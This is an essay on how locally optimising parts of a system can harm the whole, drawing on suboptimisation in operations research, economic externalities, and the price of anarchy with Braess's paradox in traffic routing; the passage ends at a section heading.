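# Local and Global Optimisation: Can Systems That Pursue Their Own Metrics Be Made to Account for the Larger Systems They Belong To?

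## Parts, wholes and the metrics they pursue

Economists, operations researchers and computer scientists study local and global optimisation in systems where many decision-makers each try to improve their own metric. What is best for each of them separately may not be best for the system they belong to. The decision-maker may be a company, a department inside it, a navigation app that picks routes for its users, or an AI agent that buys things for its owner. Each acts on a metric that covers only some of the consequences of its actions. Researchers study how large the resulting losses are and how to reduce them, with methods ranging from taxes and contracts to better metrics.

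### A purchasing department and its firm

A manufacturer has a purchasing department and an assembly department. Purchasing can buy a component for 12 per unit or a cheaper version for 10. The cheaper version fits badly, and assembly spends 5 per unit reworking it. Management judges purchasing by the price it pays, so purchasing buys the cheaper version.

| Component | Purchasing pays | Assembly spends on rework | The firm pays |
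|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Cheaper | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Purchasing has improved its metric by 2 and the firm is 3 worse off on every unit.

The purchasing department is a *part*, meaning a decision-making unit. The firm is the *whole*, the larger system that contains the part and that the part's actions affect. The price per unit is purchasing's *local objective*, the metric it tries to improve, while the firm's total cost per usable unit is the *global objective*, the metric for the whole system. When the global objective is the sum of everyone's payoffs, economists call it *welfare*. If costs count as negative payoffs, welfare in the example is −12 per unit with the better component and −15 with the cheaper one. Economists call the rework cost of 5 an *externality* because it falls on someone other than the department that causes it and is not part of that department's objective.

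An *equilibrium* is a state in which no part can better meet its own objective by changing only its own action. Suppose assembly can either rework a bad component or scrap it at a cost of 12. Then cheap components plus rework is an equilibrium, because switching would raise purchasing's cost from 10 to 12 and scrapping would raise assembly's cost from 5 to 12. This arrangement can last for years, even with competent people in both departments and a better arrangement available.

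Real metrics have the same weakness. Roland McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, listed familiar ones such as sales per dollar of selling expense for a sales department, cost per unit for production, and the monthly number of rejects for a foreman. His examples from government offices were licences granted per dollar and letters written per typist. He particularly distrusted ratios, because a firm wants gains minus costs, and a ratio can rise while that difference falls. A sales team that sells 100 at an expense of 10 has a ratio of ten to one and leaves the firm 90 after selling expenses. A team that sells 500 at an expense of 100 has a ratio of only five to one but leaves the firm 400.

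### Why everyone suboptimises

*Suboptimisation* is choosing what is best for one part of a system by a criterion narrower than that of the whole. The term comes from operations research, the use of scientific method to choose among policies, which developed around military problems in the Second World War. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Charles Hitch (1953) complained that analysts usually took the first plausible objective they thought of and then calculated with great care. He argued that analysts who use the wrong criterion answer the wrong question. Hitch was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. McKean, a colleague there, based his own account on Hitch's article.

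Neither man thought the solution was to optimise everything at once. Hitch (1955) showed in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* that choosing a future bomber this way would mean comparing too many combinations. Ten variables, such as speed, range and the location of bases, give more than 1,000 combinations if each can take just two values and more than a million if each can take four, and someone has to find the data for every combination. Organisations face a similar limit. Top managers cannot make every decision, so they divide the budget among departments, whose heads divide it again. McKean observed that a single person does this too, setting aside a sum for clothing and later choosing shoes without reconsidering how much to spend on food. According to a definition that Principia Cybernetica Web's *Suboptimization* credits to IIASA, an international institute for systems analysis, analysts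 and decision-makers "must always suboptimize". The example given is a study of a city's streetcars when the real aim is to improve all of its public transport.

Analysts can each work on a manageable piece of a problem and still reach valid conclusions, provided the criterion for the piece is consistent with the criterion for the whole. Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, described this consistency as the whole point of his earlier article. Achieving it requires understanding the general features of the larger problem, which is much easier than solving it.

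Hitch illustrated the danger with the screens of ships that protect convoys from submarines. If a navy used the obvious criterion, the probability of keeping enemy submarines from getting through the screen, it could score very well by leaving all its shipping in harbour. If someone forbids that, the criterion favours extremely dense screens. The navy could then form only a few, and too little shipping might cross the Atlantic, which is the purpose of having screens. Hitch warned that a criterion is probably wrong if it needs one constraint after another to keep it from giving absurd results.

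McKean's version of the consistency rule was that a department's analyst should apply the test that top executives would apply if they had to examine that particular problem. His example of a delivery department considering using its own trucks shows how much the analyst would have to take into account. The trucks may raise other departments' costs by leaving them with part-loads to ship by rail. They may also give the firm more freedom in placing new plants and so lower production costs. Advertisements on their sides would benefit another department. And if the trucks already stand idle in the yard, their true cost is their value in the best alternative use, which may be in another department and may exceed their resale price. Little of this appears in the delivery department's own accounts. An analyst who could trace all these effects would hardly need to suboptimise, so in practice the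 rule means looking for the few outside effects large enough to change the answer.

Some problems have few such effects. Hitch thought the Air Force could decide separately whether to extend its bombers' range with bigger aircraft or with refuelling in the air, because the choice had no first-order effect on air defence, other military operations or international politics. Analysts could settle it by comparing how many targets each option would destroy for a given budget. The choice between bases at home and bases overseas could not be made separately, since overseas bases had political and strategic consequences far beyond the bomber force. Hitch considered it an art to tell which problems could be separated from the rest.

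The consistency rule also takes the higher criterion as given. In *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, Hitch (1960) saw no essential difference between levels in the hierarchy of ends and means, so the higher criterion is as open to question as the lower one.

In the 1950s there was no theory of how the levels fit together. Hitch knew of only one discipline that had tried to supply one, economics. Hoeber (1953) quoted this remark before applying the standard tools of economic analysis to the allocation of resources in the army. *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization* (Marshall, 1953), published alongside Hitch's article, proved for a simple case the theorem behind what Hitch called the "Golden Rule" for allocating scarce resources. For a more general case, Marshall referred readers to a paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow on the basic theorem of welfare economics. That body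 of theory gives conditions under which separate decision-makers who all face the same prices together reach an efficient allocation.

### When separate choices are enough

In one case the parts need no prices and no coordination of any kind. Boyd, Xiao and colleagues (2008), in *Notes on Decomposition Methods*, call a problem *separable* when its objective is a sum of terms that each depend on one part's variables, and when each constraint also involves only one part's variables. With two parts and costs to minimise, the problem reads

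minimise f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), with x₁ in C₁ and x₂ in C₂,

where x₁ is the first part's action, C₁ is the set of actions open to it, and f₁ is the cost that depends on that action alone. The proof takes one line. If x₁* makes f₁ as small as possible and x₂* does the same for f₂, no other pair of actions can have a smaller sum, because neither term has any room to fall. Boyd, in *Decomposition Methods*, notes that the sum is not essential. Any global objective that never falls when f₁ or f₂ rises will do, for instance the larger of the two costs.

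Two factories that share no customers, suppliers, machines or budget come close to this. Their owner can simply tell each to minimise its own costs.

The purchasing example is also separable. Purchasing alone chooses the component, and that choice determines both price and rework. The full f₁ is therefore price plus rework, which is 12 for the better component and 15 for the cheaper one. A purchasing department with that objective would choose correctly without consulting anyone, but management gave it only part of f₁. So for separate choices to be enough, each part's local objective must also contain every term that its action changes.

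Interaction is a harder problem, because no rearrangement of the accounts makes the problem separable. Suppose two departments send x and y batches a day through a shared paint shop. The first earns 12x − x² and the second 12y − y². Congestion in the shop costs the firm xy in overtime, which the accountants book to general overheads. The firm's total is

W(x, y) = (12x − x²) + (12y − y²) − xy.

Each department does best by its own metric with 6 batches, which earn it 36. Together the departments earn 72, but overtime costs the firm 36, leaving it with 36. The firm does best with 4 batches from each department. Each then earns only 32, but overtime drops to 16 and the firm has 48. Without the overtime term, −xy, 6 batches each would also be best for the firm.

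The same term also makes the best x depend on y. For any given y, the firm does best when x = 6 − y/2, so the first department should send 6 if the second sends nothing and 3 if the second sends 6.

Parts that pursue their own metrics can also miss out on the benefits of interaction. *The problem of suboptimization*, an entry by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen on Principia Cybernetica Web, gives the example of wolves that can bring down a moose together but not alone. Each wolf does best by letting the others hunt and then eating from the kill, but if they all did this they would starve. The paint-shop formula can represent this kind of interaction if −xy is changed to +xy, so that each department's work makes the other's more valuable. The departments would still choose 6 each, for a total of 108. The firm does best at 12 each, for a total of 144, but both departments' own metrics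 are then zero. Heylighen uses the maxim that the whole is more than the sum of its parts to explain why suboptimisation generally fails. The separability condition is more useful because it also identifies the cases in which suboptimisation succeeds.

A shared limit can couple the parts even when the objective has no interaction term. If two departments draw on one budget, the second cannot spend what the first has spent. Danskin (1966), in *On Suboptimization*, showed how far such problems can be solved one part at a time. Suppose the objective is F(x) + G(z), with a total budget of 1 to spend on x and z. If the best overall plan gives a share a to the first part, it must also make the best use of a within that part, since otherwise a better use of the same money would improve the total. The parts can therefore work out their best plans separately for every possible split, but someone still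 has to compare the sums and choose the split with the highest.

Danskin gave an example where even this fails. A defender spreads its budget over three systems, and an opponent then divides its own budget among them to do the most damage. The best plan for all three puts 0.465 into the first system, nothing into the second and 0.535 into the third, and the opponent responds with 0.615 against the first and 0.385 against the third. If the first two systems are treated as a separate problem, with the same budgets they had in the full solution (0.465 for the defender and 0.615 for the opponent), the best allocation becomes 0.434 to the first and 0.031 to the second, which got nothing in the full solution. The two answers differ because in the full problem the opponent can respond to the allocation by moving effort from one group of systems to another, and splitting the problem removes that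 option.

### Three problems that look similar

"Local" has a different meaning in the mathematics of search, where a local optimum is a point better than everything near it but worse than something farther away. There, one searcher has one objective, and a wider search helps. The purchasing department has already found the lowest price on offer, 10, and a wider search could even leave the firm worse off. If it turned up a component priced at 9 that needed rework costing 8, purchasing would buy it and the firm would pay 17.

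A metric can also misstate the part's own goal, even when no larger system is involved. McKean told a story about a motorcycle policeman outside Chicago who was closing in on a speeding car when the driver, who had souped up the engine, suddenly pulled away. The policeman judged his own speed by the gap between the two vehicles, so he concluded that his motorcycle had stopped and got off to see what was wrong. Inside a firm, this kind of failure is harder to distinguish from a conflict between the part and the whole, because management sets the purchasing department's metric in the hope of serving the firm, and one can fairly call the price per unit a bad proxy for the firm's costs. The distinction is clear when the buyer is an independent company. The price it pays may then be exactly what it cares about, and a more accurate measure of its own costs would not help whoever has to do the rework.

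Failed teamwork is different again. Two rescue teams search the same valley for a lost hiker because their radios are down. Both want the hiker found, and a working radio would solve the problem. In the firm, assembly could phone purchasing about the rework. If purchasing then switches to the better component, the problem was a lack of information, but if it keeps buying at 10, the problem is its objective.

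## When an effect on others is an externality

A factory earns less on each additional unit it makes. After q units, its marginal profit, the profit per unit on a small extra amount, is 12 − q. Each unit also produces smoke that costs the laundry next door 4 in rewashing. The two firms have no dealings with each other, and the factory pays nothing for the smoke.

Adding up the marginal profit from zero to q gives a total profit of 12q − q²/2. The harm to the laundry is 4q, so welfare is

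W(q) = 12q − q²/2 − 4q.

| Units made | Factory's profit | Harm to the laundry | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| 8 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 12 | 72 | 48 | 24 |

The factory chooses 12 units, where its marginal profit reaches zero. Welfare is highest at 8 units, where marginal profit has fallen to 4 and equals the harm from one more unit. The last four units earn the factory 8 and cost the laundry 16, so making them lowers welfare by 8.

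The factory has made no mistake by its own metric. Its choice of 12 gives the highest possible profit, 72, so better accounts or a cleverer manager would not change it. If a careless manager stopped at 10, the factory would lose 2 in profit and welfare would rise to 30. Making 14 would also lose the factory 2, but welfare would fall to 14.

### From Pigou to Buchanan and Stubblebine

The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou gave the problem its classic treatment in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He compared what the last unit of investment yields to the investor, its marginal private net product, with what it yields to everyone, its marginal social net product. For the factory at 12 units, the first is 0 and the second is −4. Pigou's central case was a person A who provides a paid service to B and incidentally helps or harms other people, where A cannot collect payment for the help and the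 victims cannot enforce compensation for the harm.

Incidental benefits count as externalities just as harms do. A lighthouse guides ships that pay no toll, and a lamp at a private door also lights the street. Pigou thought the most important case was scientific research, whose useful results often reach people who never paid for it. Investors who count only their own returns invest too little in such things, just as the factory makes too much smoke.

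The formal version came later. Medema (2020), in *"Exceptional and Unimportant"?*, found that economists wrote almost nothing about such effects for three decades after Pigou's book. In 1952 James Meade put one into an equation, with beekeepers whose bees feed on a neighbour's apple blossom:

x₁ = H₁(l₁, c₁, x₂).

Here x₁ is the output of honey, l₁ and c₁ are the beekeepers' labour and capital, and x₂ is the output of apples. The beekeepers choose l₁ and c₁, but the apple farmer chooses x₂ and cannot charge for the nectar. Two years later Tibor Scitovsky dismissed such cases as rare, and took Meade's rustic example as a sign of this. Economists later found that beekeepers and orchard owners often make contracts with each other.

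Honey still depends on apples after the two sides sign such a contract, but the farmer now has a reason to take the honey into account. An externality therefore needs two things: one party's choice directly affects another party's output or satisfaction, and the choosing party's objective does not include that effect. Arrow (1970), in *Political and Economic Evaluation of Social Effects and Externalities*, made the related point that externalities depend on how people organise an economy. If the factory bought the laundry, the smoke would do the same damage, but the factory's accounts would now include it.

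James Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine (1962), in *Externality*, then separated externalities in general from those worth removing. They complained that economists had no rigorous definition of a concept so central to their theory of policy. They called an externality *Pareto-relevant* if someone could change the extent of the activity causing it so that the affected party gains and the acting party does not lose (quoted in Marciano, 2010, *Why markets do not fail*). The term refers to *Pareto efficiency*, a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

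At 12 units the smoke is Pareto-relevant. Cutting output to 8 would cost the factory 8 and save the laundry 16, so both would be better off if the laundry paid the factory an amount between 8 and 16 to make the cut. Whether they would agree on a payment is a question for bargaining theory. At 8 units the laundry still suffers damage of 32, but a further small cut would cost the factory at least as much as it saved the laundry, so the externality remains but is no longer Pareto-relevant. Buchanan and Stubblebine concluded that the mere presence of an externality is not even a prima facie case for intervention.

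Buchanan also believed that people are generally willing to pay for the costs they impose on others. This does not follow from the definition, and by 1965 he had limited the claim to small groups. He thought each person in a large group would find it in their interest to ignore the harm.

The size of the harm also depends on what its victims do. The encyclopedia article *External Economies And Diseconomies* uses Pigou's example of steam locomotives whose sparks set fire to crops. Suppose a ton-mile of freight costs the railway 3 cents and burns crops worth 0.5 cents. If farmers keep planting beside the track, the full cost of the freight is 3.5 cents. But they spend 0.4 cents growing those crops, so if they leave the strip unplanted, society gives up a net 0.1 cents and the full cost is only 3.1 cents. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that such harm is reciprocal, since a crop fire needs both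 sparks and crops. An analyst who takes the victims' present behaviour as fixed can therefore overstate the unavoidable loss.

### The premise that fails

In a *competitive equilibrium*, everyone takes the same prices as given, households choose what they like best, firms choose what earns them most, and supply matches demand. By the *first welfare theorem*, this equilibrium is Pareto-efficient if markets are universal. Arrow split this premise into two conditions. A household's satisfaction must depend only on what it buys, and what a firm can produce must not depend on anyone else's decisions.

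The factory breaks the second condition, because the amount of clean linen the laundry can produce from a given amount of labour and soap depends on the factory's output. If a family lived next door instead, the factory would break the first condition, because the family's satisfaction would depend on air it did not buy. The result is wasteful even if every other premise holds and the factory is small, well informed and has many competitors.

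The theorem covers far more cases than the separability condition, which requires that parts not interact at all. Two bakers who compete for flour interact, but each pays a price that reflects what the flour is worth to the other. Smoke has no such price. Frank Knight argued in 1924 that the problem is missing ownership rather than competition itself, since the private owner of a congested road would charge for its use.

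### Effects that work through prices

The textbook chapter *The Problem of Externalities* argues that the common description of externalities as effects on third parties is too loose, because almost any important economic activity affects somebody. In the early 1930s Jacob Viner distinguished *technological* externalities, which directly affect another party's production or satisfaction, as smoke does, from *pecuniary* externalities, which affect others only by changing prices. Excluding pecuniary externalities removes most of the effects that make the common description too loose.

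The encyclopedia article gives the example of an industry that employs 100,000 workers at a wage of $10.00, each making one unit. To hire another 1,000, it has to raise everyone's wage to $10.50. Its total cost rises from $1,000,000 to $1,060,500, or $60.50 for each extra unit. Only $10.50 of that is a cost to the rest of the economy, because that is what the new worker could have earned elsewhere. The other $50 is extra pay that existing workers gain and their employers lose, so nothing is wasted. Some economists, including Pigou, mistakenly took figures like this to mean that such industries produce too much.

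Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, set out the conditions for this cancelling in a general model. When a price rises slightly, sellers gain what buyers lose. Both also adjust how much they trade, but these adjustments have a negligible effect on welfare if prices reflect true costs, because everyone has already chosen the best amount at those prices. The adjustments do matter if a monopoly, a tax or a technological externality has already distorted some price.

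Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that imperfect information and incomplete markets have the same effect. Suppose buyers of used cars know only the average quality. Nine owners are selling sound cars worth 10 each to buyers, so the price is 10. Then the owner of a bad car, worth 3 to him and 2 to a buyer, puts it up for sale. The average value and the price both fall to 9.2. He gains 6.2 and the other sellers lose 0.8 each, or 7.2 together. The net loss of 1 is a real waste, because the car has gone from someone who values it at 3 to someone who values it at 2. If buyers could recognise the bad car, they would offer 2 for it and he would keep it.

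Markets are *incomplete* when people cannot buy or sell some of the contracts they would want, such as insurance against certain events. In *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) argue that effects on others through prices matter in such markets. For example, suppose farmers are deciding how much grain to store against a drought. More storage would lower prices in the drought, and labourers who must buy grain then would be willing to pay for this in good years. If no contract lets them do so, the farmers have no reason to count the benefit to labourers, and they store too little.

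Greenwald and Stiglitz remarked that "for practical purposes, all economies" have imperfect information and incomplete markets. Taken in full, their result implies that nearly every price change could be a source of waste. They proved that some taxes or subsidies could almost always make everyone better off, but they left aside the politics of enacting them. It is sensible to treat a price effect as a transfer until someone can name the distortion that makes it more than a transfer, which is easy to do in the used-car market.

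### Rivals, offended neighbours and people not yet born

Pigou thought it a fallacy to count a firm's losses to a better competitor as a social cost, even though the losses are real and nobody compensates the firm. Suppose a town's gasworks sells light at 10 and has running costs of 6. An electricity company can take its customers only by charging 6 or less, because the gasworks would rather cut its price to 6 than lose them. At 6, each customer saves 4 and the gasworks loses 4. If electric light costs 5 to supply, including the new plant, the electricity company makes 1, and society is better off by that amount. Pigou criticised towns that put off electric lighting until their municipal gas plant had worn out.

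He acknowledged that investors may build less plant if they expect new inventions to overtake them. But he believed that people invent improvements faster when they can watch the best existing methods at work, and he thought this almost certainly outweighed the lost investment, though he gave no data. The argument covers only harm that comes through prices. If the newcomer can charge 6 because it dumps ash in the river, the ash is an ordinary technological externality. If workers at the gasworks could not insure themselves against losing their jobs, the objection from incomplete markets applies.

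Economists have long included effects such as offence, which cause no damage that an accountant could record. Meade mentioned the pain or pleasure that the design of a building gives to others, and Pigou described a motoring enthusiast whose joy in owning the latest model ends when a newer one appears. If a householder paints his house purple and his neighbour hates it, the effect reaches the neighbour directly rather than through prices, so it is a technological externality. Suppose the householder would pay up to 50 to keep the colour. The externality is Pareto-relevant if the neighbour would pay 80 to be rid of it, but not if the neighbour would pay only 20.

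Measured this way, a rich neighbour's mild distaste can outweigh a poor one's misery. The method would also count offence at a neighbour's religion. One can accept that such distaste and offence are externalities and still deny that the global objective should give them any weight.

The hardest case is harm to people who do not exist yet. If a company buries waste that will leak in 150 years, its choice will directly harm people who are not party to it, so the leak is an externality. It is harder to tell whether the externality is Pareto-relevant, because the victims cannot pay the company to stop. Arrow noted that most future transactions have no present market. A government could act for the victims by borrowing to pay for safer storage and leaving them to repay the debt, and both sides might then gain. But nobody can observe what the victims would have agreed to. In 1959 Buchanan argued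 that if people reach no agreement to remove a supposed nuisance, the economist was wrong to think it inefficient. Applied to the buried waste, this test would treat any harm to future people as unimportant because they were not there to negotiate.

Some large choices determine which people will be born, so those who suffer the consequences would not otherwise have existed, and it is unclear whether the choice made them worse off. A global objective that adds up the welfare of whoever exists can still rank the outcomes, but Buchanan and Stubblebine's test cannot, because it compares the same people before and after.

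### How local objectives produce externalities

The oldest examples involve a resource that many people use and nobody owns. Viner mentioned overuse of grazing land, hunting grounds and fisheries, which he attributed to the absence of rent. Suppose the boats on a lake all reduce one another's catch. Each costs 2 a day to run and catches fish worth 12 − n a day when there are n boats. With five boats, each makes a profit of 5 and the total is 25. A sixth boat would make 4 but reduce the catch of the other five by 1 each, so the total would fall to 24. Its owner considers only the 4, so boats keep joining until there are ten, when each only covers its costs and the total profit is zero.

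When one part of a system passes costs downstream, as the purchasing department did to assembly, the harm runs in one direction. Pigou's examples include a landowner whose game preserve fills the neighbouring farm with rabbits and motorists who wear out public roads. He also agreed with Bernard Shaw that the alcohol trade should bear the cost of the extra police and prisons it makes necessary. Pigou noted that if the farmer rents his land from the same landowner, the rent will be lower to make up for the rabbits, so the landowner pays for the damage.

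In other cases the harm comes after the decision-maker's stake has ended. Pigou described tenant farmers who, near the end of a lease, exhausted the soil so badly that yields stayed low for years. A tenant with twenty years left would ruin his own harvests by doing this, but when only one year is left, most of the loss falls on the landlord or the next tenant. A reputation for careful farming may help a tenant get his next lease, but Pigou thought this a weak check because leases come up so rarely. The remedy is easier here than with smoke, since landlord and tenant already have a contract and can write compensation into it.

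The harm is hardest to foresee when other people change their behaviour in response to the optimiser. Under the Irish system of judicial rents, courts revised farm rents and relied heavily on evidence of what a farm was producing in the fifteenth year. Pigou retold the story of two brothers who had divided a farm into shares of equal value. The good farmer got a rent reduction of 7.5 per cent and the bad one got 17.5 per cent. A tenant could therefore gain by letting his land run down before the court's review, which would harm the landlord and reduce the country's output of food. A court would have missed this if it had estimated the rule's effects from the state of farms before the rule was introduced.

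### A framework for optimisers

Economists developed these ideas for markets, but the same omissions occur whenever someone writes down an objective and has a computer maximise it. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, proposed a procedure for dealing with them. They distinguish internal stakeholders, whose goals shape the objective, from external stakeholders, whom the result affects but whose goals it omits. An employee can be external in this sense. The procedure has six steps:

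1. Write down the original optimisation problem.
2. List everyone it affects, with their goals, and classify each unforeseen effect as a benefit or a drawback.
3. Identify the faulty practice that caused the effect.
4. Choose a way to quantify the effect and bring it into the problem, such as cost-benefit analysis or a tax.
5. Look for feedback and for links with other effects.
6. Decide at which layer of the organisation to make the correction.

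There are four layers: physical (direct actions and resources), regulatory (rules, taxes and subsidies), supervisory (monitoring results and correcting them as they come in) and strategic (long-term goals). Nokhiz and colleagues work through three cases, each with a different cause.

| Case | Original objective | What it omits | Cause | Correction | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office water cooler | Shorter waits, with a time slot for each employee | Informal contact among staff | Ignorance | Count the costs and benefits of employees meeting | Supervisory |
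| AI that selects job candidates | Highest scores, with weights from past hiring | Fair treatment of groups that past hiring disfavoured | Error, because past data were biased | Set a minimum hiring rate for every group | Regulatory |
| Quarterly sales campaign | Highest revenue from discounts and marketing | Customers who learn to stockpile and wait for discounts | Focus on immediate interests | Add the long-run welfare of company and customers, less harm to others | Strategic |

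Their example of a minimum for hiring is 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate, a threshold that US regulators use to flag possible bias. They call this a cap-and-trade system, but "ordinary constraint" would be a better name, because the system has no trading and its cap is a lower limit.

The procedure is useful mainly as a checklist. Step 2 requires the analyst to look for people left out of the objective, which Hitch and McKean also considered the main task. Nokhiz and colleagues have not tried the procedure in an organisation, and they acknowledge that finding all the stakeholders is still difficult and that the procedure does not resolve conflicts of values.

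More seriously, their list of causes omits cases where the damage falls on someone else. The factory knows exactly what its smoke does, has made no error and may be planning decades ahead, but it still makes 12 units because it doesn't bear the damage. In the water-cooler case, much of the damage comes back to the company through worse performance and staff who leave, so managers who cared only about profit would want to correct it once they knew.

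The mathematics also leaves a good deal to judgement. At the physical layer the optimiser minimises

f(x) + γE⁻(x) − δE⁺(x),

where f is the original cost, E⁻ and E⁺ are the harm and benefit to others, and γ and δ are weights that someone has to choose. For the factory, f is minus its profit, E⁻ is 4q and E⁺ is zero, so it makes 12 − 4γ units. A weight of 1 gives the best output, 8. A weight of one half gives 10 units and welfare of 30. With a weight of 2 the factory makes only 4 units, and welfare is 24, exactly what it was when the factory ignored the laundry.

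The same thing can happen if two layers correct for the same harm. In Nokhiz and colleagues' equations, the regulatory layer adds taxes to an objective that already includes the physical layer's penalty. If the factory's managers set γ at 1 and a regulator who does not know this also charges 4 per unit, the factory will behave as though each unit caused 8 in harm, and it will again make only 4 units.

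## How much is lost when each part optimises for itself

The purchasing department cost its firm 15 per unit when 12 was possible. Researchers compare losses like this across systems of different kinds and sizes using a ratio called the *price of anarchy*, which is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost achievable. A value of 1 means that separate choices waste nothing. The purchasing example has a value of 15/12, or 1.25. The computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the measure in 1999 to study users sharing network links, and Papadimitriou later named it.

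Most of the theory concerns road traffic, where every driver slows down others and usually pays nothing for it.

### Pigou's two roads

The standard example goes back to Pigou, and Roughgarden (2007) gives the modern version in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*. Many drivers travel between the same two places. A wide road always takes 1 hour. A narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it.

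The narrow road never takes longer than 1 hour, and it takes less if anyone stays off it. So every driver chooses it, x rises to 1, and every trip takes 1 hour. The average time for any share x is

A(x) = x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x².

| Share on the narrow road | Hours on the narrow road | Hours on the wide road | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.8125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
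| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8125 |

The lowest average is 3/4 of an hour, at an even split, so the price of anarchy is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. Compared with the equilibrium, the even split saves half the drivers half an hour, and the others take no longer. The split doesn't last, because anyone on the wide road can halve their trip by switching.

The loss comes from an externality: drivers ignore the delay they cause others. An extra driver on the narrow road spends x hours there and adds another x hours, in total, to everyone else's journeys. Drivers compare only their own x hours with the 1 hour the other road takes, so they keep joining until x = 1. Someone minimising total travel time would compare 2x with 1 and stop at x = 1/2. A toll equivalent to the x hours of delay each driver causes would make drivers stop there too.

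### Why 4/3 is the limit for linear delays

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that the total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum if delays are linear, meaning that each road takes ax + b when x drivers use it, with a and b not negative. This limit holds for any layout and any number of origins and destinations, so a city with thousands of junctions cannot waste proportionally more than two roads can.

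Their proof builds up the traffic in two halves. Let C be the total time at equilibrium.

1. Halve the traffic on every road. A road that contributed ax² + bx to the total now contributes ax²/4 + bx/2, which is at least a quarter as much. The halved traffic therefore costs at least C/4.
2. An extra driver adds 2ax + b to the total, counting the delay to others. On a road with half its traffic this comes to ax + b, exactly the delay that each driver had at full traffic. At equilibrium all drivers were on routes with the least delay, so the halved traffic is on the routes where extra drivers add least to the total. No other way of routing half the drivers is cheaper.
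3. The cost of adding a driver never falls as traffic grows. Putting the other half of the drivers back therefore adds at least C/2, however cleverly someone routes them.

The total travel time for any routing of all the drivers is therefore at least C/4 + C/2, or three quarters of C. In Pigou's network, where C is 1, splitting the drivers evenly achieves this minimum, with the narrow road contributing 1/4 and the wide road 1/2.

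### Steeper delays

Real roads often flow freely until they are nearly full and then slow down sharply. Suppose Pigou's narrow road takes xᵖ hours instead of x. Everyone still uses it at equilibrium and still takes 1 hour, but a coordinator can now achieve much more by keeping a few drivers off it. The best share on the narrow road is (p + 1)^(−1/p), and the price of anarchy is

1 / (1 − p(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p)).

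| Power p | Best share on the narrow road | Lowest average time | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 18.3 |

Roughgarden showed that this formula also gives the upper limit for every network whose delays are polynomials of degree p or less with no negative coefficients. The limit depends on how steeply delays can rise and hardly at all on the network's layout. Traffic engineers commonly model delay with a fourth-power polynomial, for which the limit is about 2.15. As p increases, the limit grows without bound, roughly in proportion to p/ln p.

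The loss can be even greater in computer networks, because waiting times rise steeply as a queue nears capacity. For a standard model of queues, Roughgarden showed that the ratio is at most about 2.1 if total traffic never exceeds 90 per cent of what the smallest queue can handle. At 99 per cent, the bound rises to 5.5.

Roughgarden and Tardos also found that, when delays rise continuously or stay flat as traffic grows, total travel time under selfish routing is never more than it would be under the best possible routing of twice as much traffic. With p = 100, for example, one unit of selfish traffic spends 1 hour in total, while two units routed by a coordinator would spend 1.05 hours. A planner who can't control drivers' routes can use this result as a rough guide to what extra capacity might achieve instead.

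### A new road that slows everyone down

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered that adding a road can make every driver's trip longer. A well-known version, which also appears in HEGL's *Braess’s Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a web page from Heidelberg University, has 4,000 drivers going from Start to End. They can go through A or through B:

- From Start to A takes n/100 minutes when n drivers use that road, and from A to End always takes 45.
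- From Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and from B to End takes n/100.

The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Then the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to go from Start to A to B to End needs only about 40 minutes. Others follow, because a road that takes n/100 minutes takes at most 40, with all 4,000 drivers on it, while the alternative always takes 45. Eventually everyone uses the link, and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody does.

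The link can still be useful, since total travel time is lowest when 500 drivers take it. Those drivers take 45 minutes each and the other 3,500 take 67.5, for an average of 64.7. The price of anarchy was 1 before the link opened and is 80/64.7, or 1.24, afterwards. In *The Braess Paradox*, Nagurney and Nagurney (2020) point out that the effect occurs only where users choose independently, without cooperating. A coordinator could always avoid it by leaving the link empty.

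When delays grow linearly with traffic and all drivers share one origin and destination, new roads can lengthen trips by a factor of at most 4/3. Drivers could still follow the old traffic pattern after the roads open, so the total travel time at the new optimum is no higher than before, and the total at the new equilibrium is at most 4/3 of that optimum. Roughgarden reports that when delays rise more steeply, one badly placed road can double everyone's travel time, but no more, and k roads can multiply it by k + 1. If drivers have different origins and destinations, the factor can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

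For networks with linear delays, Roughgarden proved that no fast algorithm for choosing which roads to close can guarantee a better result than leaving every road open, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Leaving them all open keeps travel time to at most 4/3 of the lowest achievable by closing roads.

The same mathematics applies to a weight hanging from springs and strings. In the right arrangement, cutting a taut string makes the weight rise. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that it can rise by at most a quarter of its distance from the support.

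Evidence from cities is harder to interpret. In Stuttgart, traffic did not improve after road-building in 1969 until the city closed a newly built section. But when a road closes, people cancel trips or travel by other means, so faster traffic after a closure doesn't prove that Braess's mechanism caused it.

### When selfish routing does little harm

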